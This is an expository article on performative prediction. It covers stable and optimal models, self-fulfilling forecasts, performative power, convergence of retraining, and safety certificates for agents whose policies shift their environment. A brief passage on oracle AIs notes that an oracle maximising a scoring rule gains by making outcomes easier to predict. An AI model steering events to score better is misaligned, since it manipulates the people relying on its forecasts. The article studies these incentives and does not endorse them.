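# Performative prediction, and safety certificates for AI agents that change their own environment

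## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that alter the outcomes they predict. A navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road, and it fills up. A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. In both cases, people act on the prediction and their actions change the outcome. Economists and sociologists have argued about this since at least the 1920s, and machine learning researchers took it up much later. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2020), which uses the bank example, gave the idea the mathematical form that most later work uses.

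### The assumption that performativity breaks

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a predictive model from past cases. A bank's records pair each borrower's features x (income, debts, payment history) with an outcome y (repaid or defaulted). A model turns x into a prediction, and a list of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters, determines which prediction it gives. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against what happened; squared loss, for instance, is the square of the gap between the two. The model's risk is its average loss over all the cases that might come up:

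Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(θ; z), with each case z = (x, y) drawn from D

The probability distribution D describes how often each case occurs. Training means searching for the θ with the lowest risk.

D does not depend on θ, which amounts to assuming that the applicants and their chances of default stay the same whichever model the bank chooses. This fixed-distribution assumption is harmless for many tasks, since labelling a photograph does not change what is in it. It fails for the bank because the bank uses the model to set interest rates, and those rates affect applicants' chances of default.

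Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed data distribution D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying model θ. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces. θ therefore affects this risk through both the predictions and the data.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX. Here μ is the real link between feature and outcome, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. With θ = 0 there is no feedback, and the outcome is 1 in 70% of cases with X = +1. Ordinary supervised learning fits these data with θ = 0.2, which gives a prediction of 70%. Deploying that model raises the frequency to 72%, so the prediction is now wrong even though the model fit the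 original data perfectly.

The usual remedy is to retrain, fitting each new model to the data produced under the previous one. Here retraining gives θ = 0.22, and deploying that model raises the frequency again, to 72.2%. A model is performatively stable if retraining would return it unchanged, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. The stable and optimal models can differ.

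Measuring how strongly a population reacts requires a distance between distributions. The theory mostly uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. The sensitivity ε of a distribution map is the largest distance the resulting distribution can move per unit change in the model. In the coin example, going from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2 moves 2% of the probability across the gap of 1 between the two outcomes, a distance of 0.02. Dividing by the change of 0.2 gives a sensitivity of 0.1, which is the ε in the formula.

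Data also shift for reasons unrelated to any model. A recession, for example, raises defaults whichever model a bank uses. Researchers call the general problem of learning from a distribution that changes for any reason concept drift. Performative prediction considers only changes caused by deploying the model. Perdomo and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that the general problem lacks a common language and a common objective. However, the restriction also requires that the distribution map never change, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data distribution. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call such a map "stateless". A real bank's records mix the effects of the recession with those of its own influence, so the bank cannot tell from the records alone how much of a rise in defaults it caused.

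### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling when its use pushes the outcome towards what was forecast, and self-negating when its use pushes the outcome away. The loan example is self-fulfilling and the traffic forecast is self-negating. The coin above is self-fulfilling because ε is positive; a negative ε would make it self-negating. Ludwig von Mises gave a business example of self-negation in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that the boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, which ends the boom early.

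The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His definition requires the belief to be false at the start. It troubled him that events then seem to confirm the belief, so the prophet can cite them as proof of having been right all along. Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. White unionists kept Black workers out of unions because they saw them as strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers little choice but to break strikes. He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy"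 that destroys itself, only in a footnote.

Beliefs often match later outcomes because they are true, so a match alone does not establish a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different had the person believed something else. If a pupil would have received the same marks even if the teacher had held a low opinion of them, the teacher's high opinion did not produce those marks. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the direction of cause and think their belief merely reflected the facts.

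Applicants whom the bank charged high rates do default more often, so its records match the model's predictions. To tell how much the high rates contributed to those defaults, the bank would have to know what the same applicants would have done at a lower rate. Performative prediction in the modern sense, however, is broader than Merton's idea. The forecast need not start out false, the people involved may understand what is happening, and the effect may be as small as a change from 70% to 72%.

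### Can a published forecast still come true?

If forecasts change the events they predict, perhaps no public forecast of social events can be accurate. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued something close to this in 1928. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he held that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, so economic theory and statistics alone could never make forecasting possible. He thought this problem applied to social events in general but not to natural events. A blog summary of his case, *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), mentions another objection, that economic samples are too small and too unlike one another for statistical induction.

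Two papers published in 1954 gave a formal reply to the feedback argument. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani considered market prices. Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek's work, considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no effect because nobody else hears them, from public ones, which can alter events. They asked when a public prediction could be correct even though it affected events.

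If an outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. This can be shown on a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both scaled from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve R gives the outcome for each possible forecast. Because every outcome lies between 0 and 1, R starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. R has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, called a fixed point, the forecast equals the outcome it causes. The intermediate value theorem proves this for one quantity, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to several at once.

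Suppose that when a service forecasts how full a road will be, the fraction that actually fills is R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. A forecast of an empty road would leave it 80% full. If the service publishes 0.8 instead, drivers stay away and the road is only 32% full. If it publishes 0.5, the road is 50% full, so the forecast is correct even though it influences traffic.

This is a limited answer to Morgenstern, because proving that an accurate forecast exists does not tell the forecaster what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response curve, including how far people believe the forecast, since a half-believed forecast produces a different curve with a different fixed point. He cites Rothschild's 1964 work on a market where suppliers respond to expected prices, in which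 the price never reached equilibrium when the public forecast was imperfect.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, the answer also depends on how the audience behaves. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With a substantial share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast fully, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast exists, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

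The continuity condition also matters. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. In a much simpler example, every driver avoids a road if the forecast share of drivers taking it is one half or more, and every driver takes it if the forecast is lower. The response curve jumps from 1 to 0 at the midpoint without touching the diagonal, so every forecast is wrong.

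Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may draw the forecast at random can always achieve calibration, meaning that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, even if outcomes jump as the forecast changes. The outcomes only have to lie in a bounded range. The proof includes an efficient method for finding such a predictor from data, with error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The result covers cases where the forecast changes outcomes but does not change people's features.

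The driver example shows how this works and what is wrong with it. Suppose the service announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The road is full after 0.49 and empty after 0.51, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5. The errors of +0.51 and −0.51 cancel, and they still nearly cancel under any check whose weight varies smoothly with the forecast. Yet nobody learns anything from the service, because it always announces about one half and the road is always either full or empty. Perdomo proves more generally that a predictor can pass all such calibration tests and explain none of the variation in outcomes. In his worst case, the predictor's performative risk is at least as high as that of every model in the comparison class. The 1954 standard, that a forecast match the outcome it causes, can therefore be met far more widely than Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed,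 but it is too weak to define a good forecast.

The theory that began in 2020 also studies a different kind of prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the economists considered one central forecast of one aggregate number. A machine learning model issues a separate prediction for each person, and each can change that person's behaviour. People's features can change along with the outcomes, as when applicants rearrange their finances to look creditworthy. Because the model comes from a limited family of formulas, its forecasts may be imperfect even if they are kept private.

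### From forecasts to agents

A forecast changes what it predicts only when someone acts on it, as when a driver changes route or a loan officer sets a rate. AI safety researchers have studied this case through the oracle AI, a hypothetical system that only answers questions. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, describes an oracle that maximises a proper scoring rule, a score that honest probabilities maximise as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. That guarantee no longer holds once the oracle's answers influence the world. A reader's comment under a related post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, suggests this is because the oracle gains points both for accuracy and for making the outcome easier to predict.

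An AI agent's outputs are actions, such as placing a trade, sending a message or steering a car, so it affects its environment without an intermediary. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The standard mathematical setting for policies is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Perdomo and colleagues observe that any performative prediction problem can be recast as learning a policy from rewards, though doing so loses much of the structure that makes the problem tractable.

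Designers rarely know the true probabilities, so they train or verify the agent against an environment model, which describes how the world responds to actions. A safety certificate is a proof or statistical guarantee that a policy stays safe under stated assumptions about the environment. For example, it might guarantee that a self-driving car's collision rate will stay below some limit as long as other drivers behave within certain bounds.

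A standard Markov decision process lets the agent affect the world but holds fixed the rule by which the world responds. If a self-driving car brakes, for example, the model accounts for its lower speed. But suppose other drivers learn that the car always yields and start cutting in front of it. They now respond differently to the same manoeuvre because of the policy that the safety certificate covers, a change called a policy-induced shift. The certificate's proof may contain no error, but it assumes that drivers behave as they did before they encountered the car.

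## How does a stable model differ from the best one?

A bank's lending model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the bank's current borrowers, who are responding to the deployed model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have had a lower loss had the bank deployed that one instead and borrowers responded to it. If the data distribution never changed, the same model would meet both conditions.

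### Definitions

Perdomo and colleagues define both terms through the decoupled performative risk, in which one model produces the data and another makes the predictions:

DPR(φ, θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ))

Here φ is the model in use when the data arose, and θ is the model that the bank scores on them. Performative risk is the case in which one model does both jobs:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ)

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ), the risk of a model θ on the data that result from deploying θ_PS, over all θ. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ), the risk of θ on the data that result from deploying θ itself. The optimal model's performative risk is therefore never higher than the stable model's.

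Sometimes no stable model exists. In the earlier example of a road that every driver takes if the forecast is below one half and avoids otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. An optimal forecast still exists. Under squared loss it is one half, which is off by half every time, and every other forecast is off by more. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the sensitivity is finite, the set of allowed models is closed and bounded, and the loss is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped) in θ.

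### The biased coin, worked through

The coin from the previous section, with outcome probability ½ + μX + εθX and prediction ½ + θX, makes the difference concrete. Keep μ = 0.2 but double the feedback to ε = 0.2. Under squared loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Ordinary supervised learning on data from before any deployment gives θ = μ. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) retells the example with loan applicants, where an outcome of 1 means the applicant repays. It derives a risk of ¼ − μ²/(1 − ε)² for the stable model and ¼ − μ²/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal one.

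Squared loss splits into two parts. One is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual rate. The other is the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p) for an actual rate p, which remains even if the prediction is exactly right. For applicants with X = +1 the figures are:

| Model | θ | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Squared gap | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
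| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is calibrated, since it predicts that 75% of these applicants will repay and 75% do. The optimal model overstates the repayment rate by almost seven percentage points but has the lowest risk of the three. Its forecast raises the actual rate to 76.7%, and outcomes vary less as the rate approaches 100%. The fall in variance (0.0086) outweighs the risk added by the forecast error (0.0044).

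*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the optimal model need not have the lowest risk on the distribution it produces, as the coin example shows. On the optimal model's data, θ = 0.267 has a lower risk, 0.179, so a bank that retrained would switch to it. But deploying it would change the data, and its performative risk would be 0.186, higher than the optimal model's.

The bank can therefore check whether its model is stable, but not whether it is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that to check stability, the bank collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data and compares the two. No such check exists for optimality, because current data generally don't show how another model would perform after deployment. If the bank is using the stable model and scores the optimal one on its existing records, the optimal model gets 0.194, which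 is worse than the stable model's 0.1875, even though it would perform better once deployed.

### A bound on the distance between them

In the coin example the two models are close, at 0.25 and 0.333. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. For every stable model and every optimal model,

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2 L_z ε / γ

The left side is the ordinary distance between the two models' parameters. L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit change in a data point, with the model held fixed. ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as θ moves away from its best value; a loss with γ above zero is strongly convex. The two models must be close when people react weakly, when the loss barely depends on the data, or when a small departure from the best fit raises the loss sharply.

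Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so the optimal model's risk on those data is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying the optimal model moves the distribution by at most εd, which can lower its risk by at most L_z εd. Its risk after deployment is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least (γ/2)d². Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ L_z εd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

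For the coin, γ is 2, and L_z is 2 if θ may range from 0 to 1. The theorem then guarantees a distance of at most 0.4, and the true distance is 0.083.

A designer who knows beforehand that people will react weakly can thus retrain without modelling their reactions. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) adds that stable models may be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can bound the performative effect in advance, which makes this approach hard to use in practice.

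### When the stable model is the worst one

The bound can also be too loose to help even when ε is known. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can be concave in θ (shaped like a hill) even when the loss is strongly convex and ε is small enough for retraining to converge (see the next section). Retraining may then settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, build such a case. Deploying θ places every data point at z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where β sets how strongly the data affect the best choice of θ. Substituting εθ for z gives

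PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Let γ and β equal 1, let ε be 0.75, and allow θ to range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², and a negative loss can be read as a profit. The only stable model, θ = 0, gives no profit, while the best models, θ = −10 and θ = 10, give a profit of 25. Suppose a firm starts at θ = 10 and retrains repeatedly. Each new model is the best fit to the latest data, but as θ moves from 10 to 7.5 to 5.6 and on towards zero, profit falls each time, from 25 to 14 to 8 and so on.

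Widening the range to ±100 raises the forgone profit to 2,500, and a wide enough range can make the stable model worse than the optimal one by any amount. The distance theorem still holds. In this example L_z equals β times the largest allowed θ, so for the original range of ±10 the bound on the distance is 15, and the stable model is 10 away from either end.

Miller and colleagues prove that performative risk is convex when ε is below γ/(2β), under an additional condition on how the data from a model between two others compare with a mixture of those two models' data. This threshold is 0.5 here, half the level below which retraining is sure to converge. Above it, their proof no longer guarantees convexity.

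But convexity does not make the stable model a good one. Two of their examples use scale families, in which deploying a model stretches or shrinks the spread of the data. In one, outcomes follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation εθ, where θ is the forecast. An asset might, for instance, trade at 10 on average and swing more widely the higher the published forecast. The stable forecast is m, however strongly the forecast affects the swings, while the optimal forecast is m/(1 + ε²). With ε = 1, the stable forecast is 10 and its risk, half the mean squared error, is 50. The optimal forecast is 5, which is 5 below the average price, but it halves the swings and lowers the risk to 25. The gap between the two risks grows with the square of m.

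In the other example, each person has a positive feature x, and the outcome is a random draw from an exponential distribution with mean θx. The model predicts θx. Every θ is stable because the average outcome always matches the prediction. Performative risk rises with θ², so the optimal model is θ = 0, which predicts perfectly because every outcome is then zero. If the outcome were income, everyone would earn nothing under the optimal model.

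These constructed cases show what can happen. Miller and colleagues also ran simulations. In a linear regression whose outcomes shifted with the deployed model, retraining came close to the lowest possible risk at ε = 0.01 and made no progress at ε = 100. In a simulated credit market, methods that look for the optimum (described in a later section) reached significantly higher accuracy than two retraining methods, even at ε = 0.0001. Miller and colleagues count this as evidence that stable models perform worse. But the experiment compares algorithms after a limited number of samples, so slow convergence may explain part of the difference.

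### Steering and performative power

The coin's optimal model gains by moving its population, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate that gain from ordinary learning. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss on the current population. Steering lowers the difference in brackets by moving the population to where the model's loss is smaller. When the bank replaces the stable coin model with the optimal one, its loss on the current population rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

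How much a deployer can gain this way depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this with video platforms as their running example. A platform can predict better which videos will earn money. It can also reward creators for making predictable videos, or recommend addictive ones so that viewing becomes easier to forecast and to sell. Performative power is

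P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

where z(u) is participant u's current data and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. Sensitivity gives the population's response per unit change in the model, while performative power gives the total response to the most disruptive action available. It also depends on what the investigator chooses to count: the participants, the features and the set of actions. If the bank in the coin example now uses θ = 0 and could go up to θ = 0.5, where it predicts certain repayment for X = +1, it can change the outcomes of at most 10% of applicants, so P = 0.1.

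Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power. A firm with no performative power therefore can't do better than fit the existing data, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. High power does not imply a large gain from optimising, because the bound is only an upper limit. For the bank just described, the bound is 0.4 but the actual gain is 0.011.

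"Performative Power" also examines market structure. In its model of applicants who spend money or effort to change their features, performative power is greatest when a monopolist can tailor decisions to each person, and outside options reduce it. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and neither may choose a rule that loses it money, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium. The paper also considers many identical firms that divide a population evenly. As the number of firms grows, the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model of the whole population, whereas firms that collude choose a performatively optimal one.

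Regulators already argue about steering, though not in these terms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers" away from some offers. A later section covers the attempt to measure performative power in online search.

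A firm can steer people further if they respond to a published model that it does not use for its decisions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study the case where an institution publishes θ_D and decides with θ_M, so that its loss is the decoupled risk DPR(θ_D, θ_M). They prove that the best pair has lower risk than the performatively optimal model. In the coin example, the bank could publish θ_D = 0.5, which tells applicants with X = +1 that they are certain to repay, and their repayment rate would rise to 80%. The bank would privately use θ_M = 0.3, which predicts 80%, and its risk would be 0.16, compared with 0.183 for the best model that it both publishes and uses.

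### Is low performative risk worth having?

Miller and colleagues think a designer should aim for the model with the lowest performative risk, which is the loss the deployer incurs. They think a stable model's agreement with its own data is weak evidence that the model is good, and liken it to an echo chamber, where people hear their opinions repeated and take that as confirmation. If a school predicts that a student will do badly in an exam, for example, the student may give up studying and get the low mark. The model then fits the data, so retraining gives no reason to change it.

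A model that isn't optimised for its own influence still changes what people do. In the coin example, the supervised model raises the repayment rate from 70% to 74%. When predictions are self-negating, ignoring the feedback can make a forecast both less accurate and more disruptive. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a single yes-or-no outcome whose rate moves in proportion to the forecast. Suppose that a route would be clear 70% of the time if nobody published a forecast, and that forecasts push the outcome the opposite way with a weight of 0.2. A forecaster who ignores this effect announces 70%, drivers arrive, and the route is clear 62% of the time. A forecaster who minimises performative risk announces 61.4%, and the route is clear 63.7% of the time. The second forecast is closer to the truth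 and disturbs traffic less, but it disturbs traffic only slightly less than the stable forecast would. Retraining until nothing changed would lead to an announcement of 63.3%, which would be exactly right.

The case against minimising performative risk is strongest where predictions are self-fulfilling. Tsoy and colleagues show that it then biases forecasts towards the extremes and pulls outcomes in the same direction. In their one-period model, a forecaster who starts from equilibrium and ignores the feedback is unbiased and leaves the outcome unchanged. If the forecast carries a weight of one half or more in the outcome, the risk-minimising forecast is certainty. Looking further ahead can add to the incentive to bias forecasts. When people react with a delay, a forecaster concerned with only one period has no reason to do so, but one concerned with two periods benefits from announcing a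 biased forecast first, because it makes the next outcome easier to predict.

The bank's optimal model harms applicants with X = −1, which the table above does not show. It predicts a repayment rate of 16.7% for them, and their actual rate falls to 23.3%, compared with 25% under the stable model and 30% without feedback. The bank gains equally from pushing one group towards repayment and the other towards default, since both become more predictable. Hardt and colleagues find a similar burden in their model of applicants who alter their features at a cost. A firm that optimises for the population after it has reacted sets a higher bar for acceptance than one that fits existing data, and a monopolist can leave some applicants with no net benefit from being accepted. They stress that power and harm are separate ideas, and that a large P justifies an investigation but does not establish harm.

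The two sides disagree mostly about the loss function. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that in social settings the loss must balance accuracy against the side effects of the model's influence. If the loss included everything that matters, the performatively optimal model would be the right one by definition, whether it achieved low risk by learning or by steering. Squared error measures only how well outcomes are predicted, so a low performative risk under it is no evidence that anyone other than the forecaster is better off.

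Adding a penalty for bad outcomes is not enough to repair the loss. If the two groups in the coin example are the same size, half of all applicants default under every model, and only the split between the groups changes. A bank that added a fixed penalty for each default would therefore choose the same model as before. Its loss would have to count the widening gap between the groups, so someone would have to decide how much that gap matters before optimising. The bank also cannot rely on concern for its reputation to keep it honest. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues let institutions include a penalty for deceiving their users, to reflect the risk of losing them, and found that this did not protect those users. They conclude that regulators must hold institutions accountable for what they disclose.

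## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it cycle or diverge?

Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of retraining called repeated risk minimization. The deployer sees the whole distribution that the current model θₜ produces and fits the best possible model to it:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θₜ) is the θ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ)

Retraining can come to rest only at a stable model, which G returns unchanged, and it can miss one even where one exists.

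### A linear example

Suppose a forecaster publishes a single number θ, and the outcome is then y = a + bθ. Retraining under squared loss replaces θ with a + bθ, the best fit to that outcome. Unless b is 1, there is one stable forecast, a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the difference between θ and that forecast by b. The table starts from θ = 0 with a = 1.

| b | Next four forecasts | Stable forecast | Behaviour |
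|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | converges |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.667 | converges |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | cycles |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | 0.4 | diverges |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | diverges |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | −2 | diverges |

A negative b makes the forecast self-negating, and each new forecast is on the opposite side of the stable one from the last. At b = −0.5, each forecast is half as far from the stable one as the last, so the forecasts converge. At b = −1, the distance stays the same, and the forecaster alternates between 0 and 1 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would come true. The road in the first section fills to a fraction 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, so its b is −0.6. A service that first announced an empty road would then announce 80%, 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, converging on 50%.

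A positive b makes the forecast self-fulfilling, and successive forecasts all move in the same direction. At b = 1 they rise by 1 each round and no stable forecast exists. At b = 1.5 a stable forecast exists, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

On the drivers' road from the earlier sections, which jumps from full to empty once the forecast reaches one half, retraining alternates just as it does at b = −1. Unlike in that case, no stable forecast exists, so a better search method would not help. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that level.

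### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence under three assumptions:

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, so its slope in θ steepens by at least γ per unit of distance from the best value.
- The loss is β-smooth, which means that its slope in θ changes by at most β when a data point, or θ itself, moves by one unit.

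Then for any two deployed models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, then ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, and retraining brings any two models θ and θ′ closer together. The proof compares the retrained models, G(θ) and G(θ′), which are a distance d apart.

1. G(θ) is the best fit to the data from θ. By strong convexity, the risk on those data falls at a rate of at least γd as one starts from G(θ′) and moves towards G(θ).
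2. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′. On those data, moving from G(θ′) towards G(θ) cannot lower the risk, so the slope in that direction is zero or positive.
3. The two slopes, taken at the same point and in the same direction, therefore differ by at least γd.
4. Only the data differ between them. The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and moving the data by one unit changes the slope by at most β, so the slopes differ by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
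5. Hence γd ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

When ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a stable model, because each round multiplies the gap between successive models by at most ρ. There is only one stable model, since two of them a distance d apart would have to satisfy d ≤ ρd, which forces d to be 0. Cutting the initial distance to the stable model a hundredfold takes at most 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. For the coin in the earlier sections, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε. With ε = 0.2, retraining goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248, approaching the stable model at 0.25.

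Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs all three of its assumptions, giving a counterexample for each. The features never change in any of these counterexamples.

Without strong convexity, retraining can cycle however weak the feedback is. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. For a fixed outcome, the loss is linear in θ, so retraining picks the endpoint with the opposite sign to the current model. It therefore alternates between 1 and −1 for every positive ε, although the stable model is 0. In ordinary supervised learning, a convex loss that isn't strongly convex only slows the search for the best model.

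A non-smooth loss with a sharp corner can have the same effect. With the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where again y = εθ for the deployed θ, retraining from θ = 2 alternates between −5 and 2 if ε = 0.1 and C is at least 30γ. Any positive ε produces a similar cycle if C is large enough and the range of θ is wide enough.

If ε is γ/β or more, repeated retraining can fail to settle, as the linear example shows. Squared loss has β = γ, so the threshold is 1, and retraining does not settle in the table rows with b = 1 and b = 1.5.

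The theorem's convergence rate cannot be improved either. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some problems meeting all the assumptions, the distance to the stable model shrinks no faster than ρᵗ.

These are worst cases, and retraining can behave better on a particular problem. Suppose the linear forecaster may only publish numbers from 0 to 1. With b = 1.5, the forecast rises to 1 and stays there, because 1 is the closest allowed number to the outcome of 2.5. With b = −1.5, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 instead of diverging. In a credit-scoring simulation described in the next section, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining converged within a few rounds at small ε and failed to converge at large ε.

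### Smaller steps and limited data

Repeated risk minimization fits the best model exactly at every round. Repeated gradient descent instead moves the current model a short way downhill on the risk that its own data define. With step size η, the update subtracts η times the slope of the risk at θₜ, measured on D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to the stable model if η is at most 2/(β + γ) and

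ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

As the step size η shrinks towards zero, this limit for gradient descent rises to γ/(β + γ). When β = γ, that is half the limit for full retraining. "Performative Prediction" leaves open whether gradient descent tolerates less feedback than full retraining or whether the proved limit is stricter than necessary.

In the linear example, the proof's condition is stricter than necessary for self-negating forecasts. Full retraining diverges when b = −1.5, but gradient descent with η = 0.1, starting from 0, gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and continues towards the stable forecast of 0.4, because its shorter steps don't overshoot. Shorter steps do not help when b = 1.5, because a step of any length leads away from the stable forecast.

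Real deployers see a sample and not the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but the limit on ε falls to γ/(2β), and the number of observations needed per round grows as

(1/(εδ))ᵐ

times a logarithmic factor, where δ is the target distance from the stable model and m is the number of features and outcomes in each data point. With ε and δ both 0.1, and ignoring constants, this means 10,000 observations for one feature and one outcome, and 10²² for ten features and one outcome. The proof requires the sample to resemble the true distribution in earth mover's distance, and samples fill a space of many dimensions very slowly.

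The bound is that high because of the method of proof. It even rises as the feedback weakens, when the problem should get easier. According to Farina and Perdomo, later work analysed stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each new observation. If ρ is below 1, the updated model's mean squared distance from the stable model after T observations shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the exponent does not depend on the number of data dimensions.

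### Keeping old data, and neural networks

Discarding old data makes the overshooting worse. Khorsandi and colleagues study retraining on a weighted combination of the datasets that earlier models produced, with weights that sum to 1. In the linear example with b = −1, retraining on only the latest dataset cycles between 0 and 1. Training on the average of the last two datasets instead gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.563, 0.406, ..., which converges to 0.5.

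Their theorem concerns a framework that Mofakhami and colleagues developed in 2023 for neural networks. A network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem above does not apply to it. The framework places the assumptions on the predictions instead:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction, as squared loss is.
- Its slope in the prediction never exceeds M.
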